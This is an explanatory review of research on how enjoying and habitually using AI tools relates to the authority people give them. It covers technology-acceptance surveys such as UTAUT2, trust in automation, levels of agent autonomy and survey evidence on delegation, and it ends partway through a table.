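# How the enjoyment of using AI tools shapes how much authority people hand them

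## What enjoyment, habit and delegation mean, and how one could lead to another

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, as well as answering questions. Its user has to decide how much it may do without asking. The obvious basis for that decision is how often the agent gets things right and how much damage its mistakes do, but growing fond of the software and getting used to it can also influence the user. Someone who has enjoyed using an assistant for six months may start to let it answer emails unsupervised, and it is hard for an observer to tell whether they did so because its answers were good or because it was pleasant to use.

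Delegation means letting an AI system carry out a task or make a decision on one's behalf. Authority is narrower and covers what the system may do without a person's approval. A person can delegate a large task but give very little authority, for example by having an agent write a whole tender document without being able to send it.

### Enjoyment, habit, trust and reliability

Researchers who study why people take up technology call the fun or pleasure a person gets from using a tool hedonic motivation, and they measure it by questionnaire. *A Decision Framework for Selecting Technology Acceptance and Use Models* (Britto, 2026) traces the term to UTAUT2, a 2012 questionnaire model with seven predictors of use. Older studies use the term perceived enjoyment, which requires that using the computer be pleasant in its own right, regardless of the results.

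Enjoying a tool is different from enjoying the task it is used for. A keen cook may find a recipe app tiresome, and a person who hates tax returns may hand them to an agent with a dreary interface just to be rid of them. People plausibly hand over more when they enjoy the tool and less when they enjoy the task. If a survey's only question is whether people "enjoy working with AI", the answers mix two kinds of enjoyment that may have opposite effects on delegation.

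Habit is the degree to which a person does something automatically because they have done it before. Doing something often is not enough to make it a habit in this sense. For example, a solicitor who signs many contracts but reads each one first is not signing them automatically.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Beliefs about a machine influence trust, and trust influences the intention to rely on the machine, which may or may not lead to actual reliance. An operator can trust an automatic controller but not use it because setting it up takes too long. People who doubt their own skill are more inclined to use the controller.

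Measured reliability is how often a system is right or safe when tested. Perceived reliability is the user's estimate of this. It overlaps with performance expectancy, the belief that a technology will help one do a task better, which older studies call perceived usefulness. The overlap is partial because a fast, slightly careless tool can still be very useful. Calibration is Lee and See's term for the match between trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They add that trust can also be too coarse. A person who trusts an assistant equally with spelling and tax law, for example, has not distinguished between its functions.

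Overtrust leads to over-reliance, which means accepting what a system does, or not checking it, when it is wrong. Lee and See's examples long predate current AI systems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can also do harm, as when some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

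### A ladder of authority

Authority comes in degrees, and five rungs cover most of what people now grant to AI systems.

| Rung | What the system may do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggest; the person acts | A chatbot proposes wording for a complaint, and the tenant writes and sends the letter |
| Approval of each action | Act after a separate yes to every step | An assistant drafts a reply to the dentist and waits for a tap on "send" |
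| Approval of a plan | Carry out all the steps of a plan after one yes | A traveller accepts an itinerary, and the assistant books the train and then the hotel |
| Auto-approve | Act without asking, within a job the person has started | An assistant sorts and deletes old photographs while their owner cooks dinner |
| Standing access to accounts | Keep the logins and act at any time | An assistant holds the password to a bank account and pays bills as they arrive |

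Some products already offer several of these levels as settings. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which the user reviews every action, according to its documentation. Other modes allow file edits without review, start with a plan, or leave approvals to the software, and users can switch between modes with a keyboard shortcut.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) built a similar scale based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy and need not let it rise with capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. An agent's level of autonomy alone therefore doesn't show how good it is, which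 matters when asking whether people hand over authority because they enjoy using an agent or because it is reliable.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which expands or shrinks with the tools available. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. The five rungs above combine the two, especially at the top, where standing access lets the system do more and ask less often. A person could also mix rungs, for instance by giving an assistant permanent access to a calendar but still approving every change.

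### Usefulness first, except where people want fun

By 1992, research on office computers had established that people plan to use software they find useful, but had not examined what enjoyment adds. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivation to Use Computers in the Workplace* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1992) reports two studies of this question, one on word processors and one on business graphics programs. Usefulness predicted people's intention to use the software four to five times as strongly as enjoyment did. With other predictors held fixed, a rise of one standard deviation in usefulness went with a rise in intention of 0.68 standard deviations in the word-processing study and 0.79 in the graphics study. For enjoyment, these path coefficients (β) were 0.16 and 0.15.

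The word-processing study also measured actual use, which correlated 0.63 with intentions. Davis and colleagues found that usefulness and enjoyment affected use only through intentions. Multiplying their effects on intentions by 0.63 implies that one standard deviation more enjoyment went with about 0.10 standard deviations more use, compared with 0.43 for usefulness. The two also reinforced each other, so enjoyment mattered more in software that people already found useful.

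The ranking changes for systems that people use for pleasure. According to tesschin's reading notes, *Hedonic vs Utilitarian No.1*, van der Heijden (2004) surveyed visitors to a Dutch film website and found that enjoyment and ease of use predicted their intentions better than usefulness did. Van der Heijden argues that designers of work software aim for productive use, while designers of pleasure software aim for prolonged use. People use the same AI assistant for both work and pleasure, such as drafting invoices and making up bedtime stories, so neither the 1992 ranking nor the 2004 one necessarily applies.

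Both studies dealt with use, not delegation, and users could not hand authority to a word processor in 1992. The studies also measured usefulness by users' opinions, not by a test. Research on automation is more relevant because autopilots and plant controllers do act. Lee and See describe a loop in which people who trust a system rely on it, see how it behaves, and usually come to trust it more. People who distrust it switch it off and learn nothing further about it. Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, which is a different goal from making a product as likeable as possible.

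### Four routes from pleasure to authority

Enjoying an AI tool could lead people to give it more authority by making its use a habit, influencing their judgement, making checks annoying, or keeping them from changing the default settings. These are hypotheses, and the evidence for each covers only some of the steps from enjoyment to greater authority.

**Habit.** People who enjoy a tool use it more, and they come to do frequent actions, including clicking "approve", without thinking. Britto explains that in UTAUT2, habit affects use directly as well as through people's intentions, so people can keep using a tool after they stop enjoying it. Lee and See add that people monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even when occasional faults occur.

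Frequent use also gives people real evidence about how well a tool works. Lee and See point out that when automation carries out actions, an operator has to rely on it to see how it performs. A heavy user who grants an agent more authority may therefore be acting out of habit, or may have watched it succeed many times. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare people who have seen the same successes and failures but differ in how automatic their approvals have become. Failures also limit how much authority people grant, since trust tends to depend more on a system's worst behaviour than on its average.

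**Liking that raises perceived competence.** Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by consulting their overall feeling about it, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic. They argued that risk and benefit actually tend to rise together, because society seldom tolerates activities with high risk and little benefit. People nonetheless associate higher benefit with lower risk, and whatever they like seems both useful and safe.

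In one experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text had not discussed benefits. The texts shifted the intended rating in the intended direction in only half of the trials. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

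In a separate experiment, Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian students rate 23 hazards, and gave some of the students only about five seconds per rating. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. If the difference is real, people rely more on their feelings when hurried, which would matter for anyone approving an agent's actions quickly.

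Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the text experiment with 1,552 people and again found that ratings of risk and benefit moved in opposite directions, except that a text about low benefits left perceived risk unchanged. They also noted that neither the original nor the replication shows that feelings cause this pattern. Readers might instead infer that a well-run industry is probably a useful one. None of the participants was using a tool, so the claim that people who like an agent underestimate its errors remains an extrapolation from how people judge technologies like nuclear power.

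Lee and See collect findings that make the extrapolation more believable, because they show that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. In a survey of over 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended on things like quick responses and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

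Questionnaires struggle to separate how much people like a tool from how good they think its output is. In *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 103 Thai students after a workshop of about two hours on a platform for building AI workflows. Enjoyment and perceived output quality correlated at 0.77, the highest of fifteen pairs of scales, and statistical tests found one general attitude instead of the six separate ones the questionnaire was designed to measure. Pyae suggests that the beginners' overall impression may have shaped all their answers (a halo effect), or that asking everything at once in a short form may have produced the overlap. Good output also makes a tool more fun to use, so quality may influence enjoyment rather than the reverse.

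Under Claude Code's original settings, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes as purposefully conservative, the user must approve every file the agent writes and every command it runs. These requests interrupt the user's work, and users refuse only 3% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Each interruption is more unwelcome when the session is pleasant and absorbing.

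A small calculation, invented purely as an illustration, shows how this can tip a decision. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of checking it. If a check catches every error, checking pays when

p × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier. There is a 0.5% chance of a mistake that would lose the user £2,000, so the expected loss is £10. A check takes £3 worth of the user's time, so they should check. But if stopping also spoils their concentration and enjoyment, and they would pay £8 to avoid that, the full cost of the check is £11 and they skip it. They might also skip it without that extra £8 cost, if they like the agent so much that they put the chance of a mistake at 0.1%. The expected loss then looks like £2, which is less than the £3 check, although the true figure is still £10.

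The two cases would look identical in a log of clicks, but they need different remedies. Showing the agent's true error rate would get the overconfident user to start checking again. It wouldn't help a user who already knows the rate and resents the interruption, who needs a quicker or less irritating check. It also matters who would lose the £2,000, because an employee who skips the check keeps the £8 of pleasure but risks the firm's money.

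Repetition makes the error harder to notice. Checking 200 such payments would cost £600, while the expected losses from not checking are £2,000. Yet a user who never checked would have a 37% chance of getting through all 200 without a mistake, and could easily take that as proof that checking would have been a waste of time.

Skipping a check is not necessarily over-reliance. If an error costs £2,000 and a check costs £3, as before, checking is not worthwhile when the agent errs in fewer than 0.15% of cases. More generally, Lee and See note that imperfect monitoring may be the best policy if it balances the cost of monitoring against the probability of failure. They also report that people catch almost all failures when monitoring is their only job but miss many when they have other tasks. This is a problem for agents, since much of their appeal is that they free people to do other things.

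A user may accept a default without ever deciding how much authority to give an AI tool. On most Claude Code plans, Anthropic has made the default auto mode, in which the software handles permission decisions and safeguards monitor actions before they run. Users can return to approving each action with one key press, so effort hardly explains why anyone would stay in auto mode. A smooth session gives people no reason to look at the settings, and looking at them would interrupt it. Those who stay may equally have considered the choice and decided that the agent is good enough. Users who turn auto mode on grant the same authority as those who find it already on, but only the first group makes a visible choice that researchers could try to trace to enjoyment or to the agent's reliability.

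## Surveys of why people use AI: the UTAUT2 questionnaire

Researchers mostly study why people use AI tools by surveying them, and UTAUT2 is one of the most popular questionnaires. It measures enjoyment, habit and expected performance together, so researchers can compare how strongly each correlates with people's plans to keep using a tool.

### How the questionnaire works

*Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Thong and Xu, 2012) extends a 2003 model of how employees take up software at work. The original model had four predictors, and the paper adds hedonic motivation, price value and habit to suit consumers, who choose and pay for their own technology. Respondents rate statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The hedonic motivation statements are that using the technology is fun, enjoyable and very entertaining. The habit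 statements include "I am addicted to using mobile Internet" and "I must use mobile Internet".

| Predictor | What the respondent rates | β for intention in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Whether the technology is useful, saves time and raises productivity | 0.21 |
| Effort expectancy | Whether it is easy to learn and use | 0.16 |
| Social influence | Whether people who matter to them think they should use it | 0.14 |
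| Facilitating conditions | Whether they have the equipment, knowledge and help they need | 0.16 |
| Hedonic motivation | Whether using it is fun | 0.23 |
| Price value | Whether it is worth the money | 0.14 |
| Habit | Whether using it has become a habit, an addiction or a must | 0.32 |

The model treats intention as a weighted sum of the seven scores:

intention = β₁ × performance expectancy + β₂ × effort expectancy + β₃ × social influence + β₄ × facilitating conditions + β₅ × hedonic motivation + β₆ × price value + β₇ × habit + error

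The software expresses every score in standard deviations from the sample's average, which makes the weights comparable. The error term covers variation in intention that the seven scores don't explain. In the 2012 sample, one standard deviation of enjoyment was about 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. If two users differ by that much in enjoyment and match on the other six scores, the model predicts that their intentions will differ by 0.23 standard deviations. This prediction compares different people, so it doesn't show how much more people would use a product if it became more fun.

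A second equation predicts use from intention (β = 0.33), habit (0.24) and facilitating conditions (0.15). Enjoyment can affect use in this model only through intention, so its total is 0.23 × 0.33, or about 0.08. Habit has both a direct and an indirect path, which total 0.24 + 0.32 × 0.33, or about 0.35. Habit's association with use is therefore more than four times as strong as enjoyment's. Performance expectancy, or perceived usefulness, has a total of 0.07, about the same as enjoyment. In the 1992 studies of office software, usefulness mattered far more than enjoyment.

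### The 2012 study

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the model on users of the mobile internet in Hong Kong, which then meant ringtones, picture messages and simple games as well as email and websites. They recruited people through a banner on a popular web portal for government services, offered a prize draw, and received 4,127 valid responses. Four months later, 2,220 of these people reported how often they used each of six applications. The researchers then removed anyone who had never used the mobile internet, since such people could not answer questions about habit, leaving 1,512 respondents with an average age of about 31.

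People usually summarize the study by saying that UTAUT2 raised the variance explained from 56% to 74% for intention and from 40% to 52% for use, compared with the older model. Variance explained is the share of the differences between people that the predictors account for. These figures come from versions of the models with many interaction terms, which let a predictor's weight change with a person's age, gender and experience. Without those terms, the variance explained rose from 35% to 44% for intention and from 26% to 35% for use. Both sets of increases combine the effects of all the new predictors, so we can't tell from them how much enjoyment added by itself.

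Enjoyment mattered most to younger men who were new to the mobile internet, and habit mattered most to older men with long experience of it. Venkatesh and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that novelty wears off while repetition strengthens the link between a situation and a response. If the same is true of AI tools, enjoyment would matter for the first few months and habit after that. But the study compared people who had used the mobile internet for different lengths of time and did not track how any one person's reasons for using it changed.

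Psychologists disagree about how habit works, and the 2012 model allows for both main accounts. In one, a person who has often checked email in a taxi stores a favourable view and an intention, and getting into a taxi activates them. In the other, getting into a taxi triggers the action directly, without an intention. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that changing the surroundings can break a direct link, but a stored intention changes only if the person's beliefs change. The same would presumably apply to someone who approves an agent's requests by habit. A redesigned approval button might interrupt an automatic click but would do little to change a settled belief that the requests are harmless.

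### Surveys of generative AI disagree

Researchers have since put the same questions to users of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption among Generation Z students in Turkish higher education* (Küçük and Çalışkan, 2026) surveyed 346 students at a large public university, 45% of whom used such tools daily. Enjoyment predicted the students' intentions to use the tools better than any other factor measured.

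Acosta-Enriquez, Villena Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence as a Teaching Strategy Among University Professors*, surveyed 318 teachers at ten universities in Peru, all with some experience of using AI in their work. Habit was the strongest predictor of their intention to use AI. The researchers also added a scale for teachers' skill at integrating technology, which predicted intention better (β = 0.263) than enjoyment or performance expectancy did.

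In *Psychological determinants of GenAI adoption for foreign language education*, Wang and Liu (2026) surveyed 632 people about learning languages with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and again got a different result. Enjoyment had no detectable effect on intention to use the tool, and people with stronger habits intended to use it less. Social influence was the strongest positive predictor, at 0.295.

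| Survey | Respondents | Hedonic motivation | Habit | Performance expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and colleagues | 1,512 mobile internet users, Hong Kong | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Küçük and Çalışkan | 346 students, Turkey | 0.322 | 0.199 | 0.209 |
| Acosta-Enriquez and colleagues | 318 university teachers, Peru | 0.167 | 0.405 | 0.129 |
| Wang and Liu | 632 people asked about language learning | 0.037 (not significant) | −0.293 | 0.123 |

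Some of this disagreement may be real, since students who play with a chatbot and teachers who prepare lessons with it are doing different things. But each ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table.

In the Turkish survey, the 95% confidence interval is 0.17 to 0.48 for enjoyment and 0.03 to 0.51 for performance expectancy, so performance expectancy could easily be the stronger of the two. On their own, they correlated with intention almost equally, at 0.72 and 0.70. Küçük and Çalışkan had also dropped two of the four statements about performance, on productivity and on finishing tasks faster, because these did not fit statistically with the rest. Enjoyment's larger estimate therefore comes from a comparison with a measure of usefulness that lacked two of its most practical statements.

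In the Peruvian data, habit has an even larger role in use than in intention. Habit's direct coefficient for use was 0.464, and the path through intention adds 0.405 × 0.303, for a total of about 0.59. Enjoyment contributes 0.167 × 0.303 through intention, or about 0.05. A gap that large suggests the habit scale may partly measure use itself.

The language-learning survey is the hardest to interpret. It ran from 26 October 2024 to 29 January 2025, but Wang and Liu say the DeepSeek model launched on 20 January 2025. Unless respondents had an earlier DeepSeek model in mind, most of them can't have had a habit of using it. Wang and Liu suggest that the habit scale may have measured people's established ways of studying, which would make them less inclined to use a new tool. That would explain the negative sign, but the result would then not be about habit in the UTAUT2 sense. The enjoyment results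 are odd too, because the enjoyment scale's correlation with every other scale was below 0.1 in size. Its correlation with performance expectancy was 0.04, compared with 0.69 in the Turkish survey. It is hard to believe that people's enjoyment of a learning tool is unrelated to whether they find it useful, easy or worth the price, so a fault in the measurement seems at least as likely as a real absence of any effect.

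Most participants in this literature are students. Matthes, Reinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information*, surveyed the wider public instead, questioning 1,990 people aged 16 to 74 in Austria, Denmark, France and Serbia in September 2024. Performance expectancy, habit and enjoyment all predicted intention in all four countries. Each additional point of performance expectancy on the seven-point scale went with 0.44 to 0.53 points more intention, depending on the country. The range was 0.28 to 0.32 for habit and 0.22 to 0.45 for enjoyment. Enjoyment's coefficient was nearly as large as performance expectancy's in Austria but less than half as large in Denmark. These coefficients are in scale points, so they don't belong in the table above.

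### What happens when researchers pool the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which evens out the quirks of single samples. The largest one here, *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)* by Blut, Chong, Venkatesh and colleagues, covers 1,935 samples with 737,112 users of all sorts of technology, from mobile banking to medical records. Intention to use a technology correlated at 0.53 with enjoyment, 0.64 with performance expectancy and 0.66 with habit. The correlation with enjoyment varied widely by setting, mostly falling between 0.26 and 0.81.

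When Blut and colleagues put all seven predictors into one equation, the coefficient for habit was 0.40 and for performance expectancy 0.31, but for enjoyment it was only 0.08. The drop from 0.53 to 0.08 follows from what "holding the other predictors fixed" does to predictors that overlap. With just two of them, the formula is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two predictors with intention, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. In the pooled data, enjoyment and performance expectancy correlated at 0.58, so enjoyment's coefficient beside performance expectancy alone is (0.53 − 0.58 × 0.64) / (1 − 0.58²), or about 0.24. People who enjoy a tool also tend to find it useful, and each coefficient reflects only what the other predictor can't account for. Adding five more predictors, most of which also overlap with enjoyment, lowers enjoyment's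 coefficient to 0.08.

The same arithmetic can shrink the coefficient for performance expectancy. When Blut and colleagues added compatibility, meaning how well a technology fits the user's way of life, its coefficient was 0.64. The coefficient for performance expectancy fell to 0.06 and the one for enjoyment to about zero, although nothing about the users had changed. A ranking of predictors therefore depends heavily on which other questions are on the form, which is one more reason why surveys with different sets of scales rank different predictors first. Researchers don't always choose the set carefully. Britto argues that they often pick an acceptance model for practical reasons and give no conceptual justification.

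Two other meta-analyses deal with generative AI. *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled 27 studies and found that intention correlated 0.19 with enjoyment and 0.39 with performance expectancy. The enjoyment figure isn't comparable with the 0.53 above, because where a study reported only coefficients, Diao and colleagues converted the positive ones into correlations by adding 0.05. Coefficients leave out the overlap between predictors, and adding 0.05 restores very little of it.

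Santini, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption*, combined 30 studies with over 14,000 respondents in 16 countries. They modelled enjoyment as an influence on how useful and how easy to use people find ChatGPT, and found a positive effect on both. Perceived usefulness and ease of use were in turn associated with better attitudes toward ChatGPT and stronger intentions to use it.

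This result is compatible with the idea that liking a tool makes it seem more competent, but it isn't a test of that idea. If enjoyment does raise perceived usefulness, an equation that holds usefulness fixed leaves out part of enjoyment's influence, and 0.08 is too low. Finding a tool useful could equally make people enjoy it more. Santini and colleagues assumed in their model that enjoyment affects perceived usefulness, but correlations between answers given at the same time fit both directions equally well.

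The pooled data also cover the first step of the habit route, in which people who enjoy a tool come to use it automatically. Enjoyment and habit correlated at 0.42 across the studies in the meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues, and the correlation was the same in the Turkish survey. But in the original Hong Kong sample it was −0.21, meaning that people with stronger mobile internet habits tended to enjoy it less. This may be because enjoyment fades as use becomes routine. If so, current enjoyment would be a poor guide to how automatic someone's use has become, and researchers would need to measure enjoyment early and habit later to see whether one leads to the other.

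### One person answering every question

In most of these surveys, the same person reports their enjoyment, habits, beliefs and intentions on one form within a few minutes. People who tend to agree with statements, or who are in a good mood, give higher scores on all of these, which makes the scores correlate. Researchers call this common method bias.

Researchers who use the model have tried to rule out the possibility that the survey method itself inflates the correlations. In the 2012 study, Venkatesh and colleagues collected the data on use four months after everything else, so a passing mood could not have affected both. They also added a factor to the model to represent the survey method. It explained under 2% of the variance in the answers on average, compared with about 70% for the factors that the questions were meant to measure. Finally, they used one of the smallest correlations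 in the data, 0.02, as an estimate of the inflation and subtracted it from all the others, which made no significant difference. Küçük and Çalışkan used a simpler test, checking whether a single factor could account for most of the variation in all the answers. It accounted for 44%, below the conventional limit of 50%.

These checks are only partly reassuring. The four-month gap separates use from the predictors, but people answered the enjoyment and intention questions on the same form and reported their own use. Subtracting 0.02 everywhere only removes inflation that affects every pair of answers equally. It would miss the effect of someone's fondness for a product, which could raise their scores for fun, usefulness and intention without affecting their answers about price or the help available. A survey can also pass the 50% limit with nearly half of its variation in a single factor.

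Fondness of this kind may explain the single general attitude that Pyae found among Thai students. One factor accounted for 73% of the variation in their answers, far over the limit, and Pyae advises reading the correlations between the scales as upper bounds. The form had only two statements per scale, all worded positively and in a fixed order, which makes it easy to tick the same box all the way down. Küçük and Çalışkan got better results with a longer questionnaire of 22 statements. A model with eight separate factors fitted their data well, and overlap between scales ranged from 0.41 to 0.77, under the usual ceiling of 0.85. Their respondents could evidently tell fun from usefulness, but with overlap as high as 0.77, a general fondness could still have had a large influence on their answers.

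The meta-analysis of student surveys offers slight evidence for the same view. Students' attitude to using AI, meaning their overall judgement of whether it is good or bad, correlated with intention at 0.58, well above the correlations for performance expectancy and enjoyment. If much of what the separate scales measure is this overall judgement, then whether enjoyment or usefulness predicts intention better depends partly on which set of statements measures that judgement more accurately.

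A person who agrees on the questionnaire that using AI has become a habit has already said that they use it a lot, so it is unsurprising that they plan to continue. Venkatesh and colleagues reasonably distinguish habit from experience, because two people can use a technology for the same three months and form habits of different strength, but the statements don't capture this distinction very well. For example, "I must use mobile Internet" could describe an employee whose job requires it. It is also awkward to ask people to notice and report what they do without thinking.

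Matthes and colleagues similarly caution that much of the variation in their habit scores may simply reflect whether respondents had ever used AI for health questions. One of the habit statements was "I automatically turn to generative AI whenever I have questions about my health", and 60% of respondents had never used AI for that purpose. The large habit coefficients in Peru may be less affected, since all the teachers had used AI, but the scale could still separate frequent users from occasional ones.

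The choice of respondents also limits the results. The Turkish and Peruvian surveys included only people who had already used AI, so they missed anyone put off by reports of its mistakes. Students are easy to recruit but unusual, because they mostly choose their own tools and seldom answer to an employer for the results. Blut and colleagues report that the effects of enjoyment tended to be stronger in student samples. The average correlation between enjoyment and use was 0.47 among students and 0.38 among others, although this difference was not statistically significant.

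### Reliability and authority are missing from the form

None of the seven scales measures how often a tool is right. Performance expectancy comes closest, but it measures users' own views of usefulness, speed and productivity. Two students could both strongly agree that a chatbot makes them more productive even if one gets a wrong answer one time in a hundred and the other, without noticing, one time in ten.

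Adding a scale for output quality, as Pyae did, doesn't solve this, because that scale also measures opinion. The Thai students rated output quality at 4.16 out of 5 on average. Of the thirteen who also wrote substantive comments, two complained about accuracy or reliability, and one of them called the results inconsistent and inaccurate. Such complaints aren't visible in the average score, and neither the score nor the comments measure how often the software failed.

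Matthes and colleagues left out trust and perceived risk, arguing that performance expectancy partly covers them because people expect less from a tool they distrust. That may be so, but people can expect a tool to be accurate without being able to tell whether it is. In their data, people's confidence in finding and understanding health information was unrelated to whether they intended to ask an AI, so those least able to spot a wrong answer were about as willing to ask as everyone else.

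The surveys therefore compare enjoyment with perceived usefulness. Even if usefulness predicted planned use better than enjoyment did, that wouldn't show that people respond to reliability. Researchers would also need to measure how often each respondent's tool was wrong, for instance by checking a sample of the answers it had given them. They could then test whether people with more accurate tools planned to use them more, and whether, among people whose tools were equally accurate, those who enjoyed them planned to use them more.

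The outcome in these surveys is even further removed from delegation. The statements about intention cover whether people plan to continue using a technology and to use it frequently. Intention is only loosely related even to actual use. Blut and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 between the two, so intention accounts for about a quarter of the differences in use.

Use is also a poor measure of authority. The 2012 study scored use by how often people opened each application, from "never" to "many times per day". On that scale, someone who asks a chatbot forty questions a day and checks every answer is a heavy user, although the chatbot can only give advice. Someone whose assistant has standing access to a bank account and pays the bills might look at it once a month and count as a light user. People need to open an agent less often when it can do more unattended, so at the highest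 levels of authority, use could even fall as authority rises.

A questionnaire could instead measure how much authority people would give a tool, with statements such as "I would let this assistant send emails without showing them to me first". Surveys about AI agents and automated cars include questions closer to this. The UTAUT2 results can't replace those surveys, because people may have different reasons for using a tool often than for no longer checking it. A person might open a chatbot every evening because it is entertaining and still refuse to let it book a flight.

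## Surveys that ask what people would hand over to an AI

A smaller group of surveys comes closer to measuring how much authority people would give an AI. Researchers describe an AI system that takes actions or fills a role such as doctor, then ask people whether they would accept it or how much of a job they would want it to do. Several of the surveys also measure enjoyment. They test whether people who like AI say they would give it more to do, but they don't observe anyone delegating. Usage records are a better source for that.

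### Assistants and agents

In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an agent mode, which can make purchases, answer messages and schedule meetings for its user. Shortly before the release, *Toward agentic AI*, by Hasselwander, Sunio and colleagues, surveyed 407 people in the Philippines who had all used generative AI. They read a description of an AI "super assistant" and rated their willingness to accept one, but the statements about fun and novelty concerned the AI tools they already knew. The survey therefore relates enjoyment of chatbots to acceptance of an agent the respondents had not tried.

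Hasselwander and colleagues analysed the answers in two ways, and enjoyment looks important in only one of them. In their path model, people who enjoy AI tools expect the assistant to be easier to use (β = 0.271), those who expect it to be easy feel better about it (0.255), and those who feel better about it are more willing to accept it (0.373). Multiplying these gives enjoyment a total effect on acceptance of 0.026, which is close to zero. Novelty's total effect was larger, at 0.093, because the model also links it to expected performance.

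Their second method, necessary condition analysis, looks for combinations of answers that hardly ever occur. If almost nobody who wants the assistant dislikes AI tools, then enjoyment may be a precondition for wanting it, even though many people who enjoy AI tools don't want the assistant. Enjoyment was the strongest such condition for acceptance, at 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of performance expectancy at 0.161 and novelty at 0.160. To score 80% of the way up the acceptance scale, a respondent had to score at least 46.5% of the way up the enjoyment scale.

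The path total is tiny mostly because Hasselwander and colleagues' model lets enjoyment affect acceptance only through that chain of three steps, and multiplying three fractions gives a small number. The enjoyment and acceptance scales were closely related, with an estimated correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.72 between performance expectancy and acceptance. But one of the three acceptance statements is about feeling happy to interact with the assistant, so some of the 0.76 correlation may come from people reporting the same feeling twice.

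Respondents also chose up to three tasks they would consider delegating. Online research was the most popular, chosen by 245 of the 407, followed by translation with 184. Only 26 chose planning travel, which included booking flights and hotels, and 20 chose making purchases. A chatbot needs very little authority to do research or translation, while bookings and purchases involve spending the user's money. Because people had only three choices, they may still have been willing to delegate tasks they left out. Still, these respondents rated the fun of AI at about 4 out of 5 and mostly picked tasks that need little authority. Checking whether those who enjoyed AI most were more likely to choose purchases would be a more direct test, but Hasselwander and colleagues related enjoyment only to acceptance in general.

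People who already use an agent can give better-informed answers than people who don't. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can work with its user's files, run commands on the computer and connect to messaging services. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026) surveyed 436 people who had used it. A favourable attitude to OpenClaw predicted a stronger intention to keep using it (β = 0.49). Distrust predicted a weaker intention, but the association was smaller (β = −0.22).

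Attitude here means thinking that OpenClaw is a good idea and liking the idea of using it, which is broader than having fun. People who thought OpenClaw more efficient and productive than the alternatives also had a better attitude (0.32), so the effect of these benefits on intention through attitude was 0.32 × 0.49, or about 0.16. Perceived risk, which includes worry about incorrect or harmful results, had an effect on intention through distrust of 0.28 × −0.22, or about −0.06. Users' plans thus depended more on the benefits they saw than on their worries about errors. However, people with serious worries may never have installed OpenClaw, which would make worry look less important than it is.

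Du's outcome measure is still continued use. Two respondents who both plan to keep using OpenClaw get the same score, even if one runs it on a spare computer with no passwords on it and the other connects it to their main email account.

### Letting a car drive

The largest test of enjoyment and ceding control is *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026), an analysis of answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about conditionally automated (Level 3) cars. These cars steer, accelerate and brake by themselves in certain conditions, such as on a motorway or in a traffic jam. The driver can do something else but must take over when the car signals. This is similar to auto-approve, because the driver starts the trip and the car then acts without needing approval for each action.

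The data came from L3Pilot, an EU-funded project. Respondents read a standard description of the car and then rated statements based on UTAUT2, excluding its habit and price scales. Performance expectancy was the strongest direct predictor of intention to use the car (β = 0.382), followed by social influence (0.331) and enjoyment (0.185). Ease of use and practical support had coefficients below 0.06.

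Enjoyment was also related to performance expectancy, with a coefficient of 0.389. People who expected the car to be fun also expected it to be useful, which is what one would find if liking a machine makes it seem more competent. Saravanos added up all the routes from enjoyment to intention in the model:

| Route from enjoyment to intention | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | 0.185 |
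| Through performance expectancy | 0.389 × 0.382 | 0.149 |
| Through ease of use | 0.194 × 0.054 | 0.010 |
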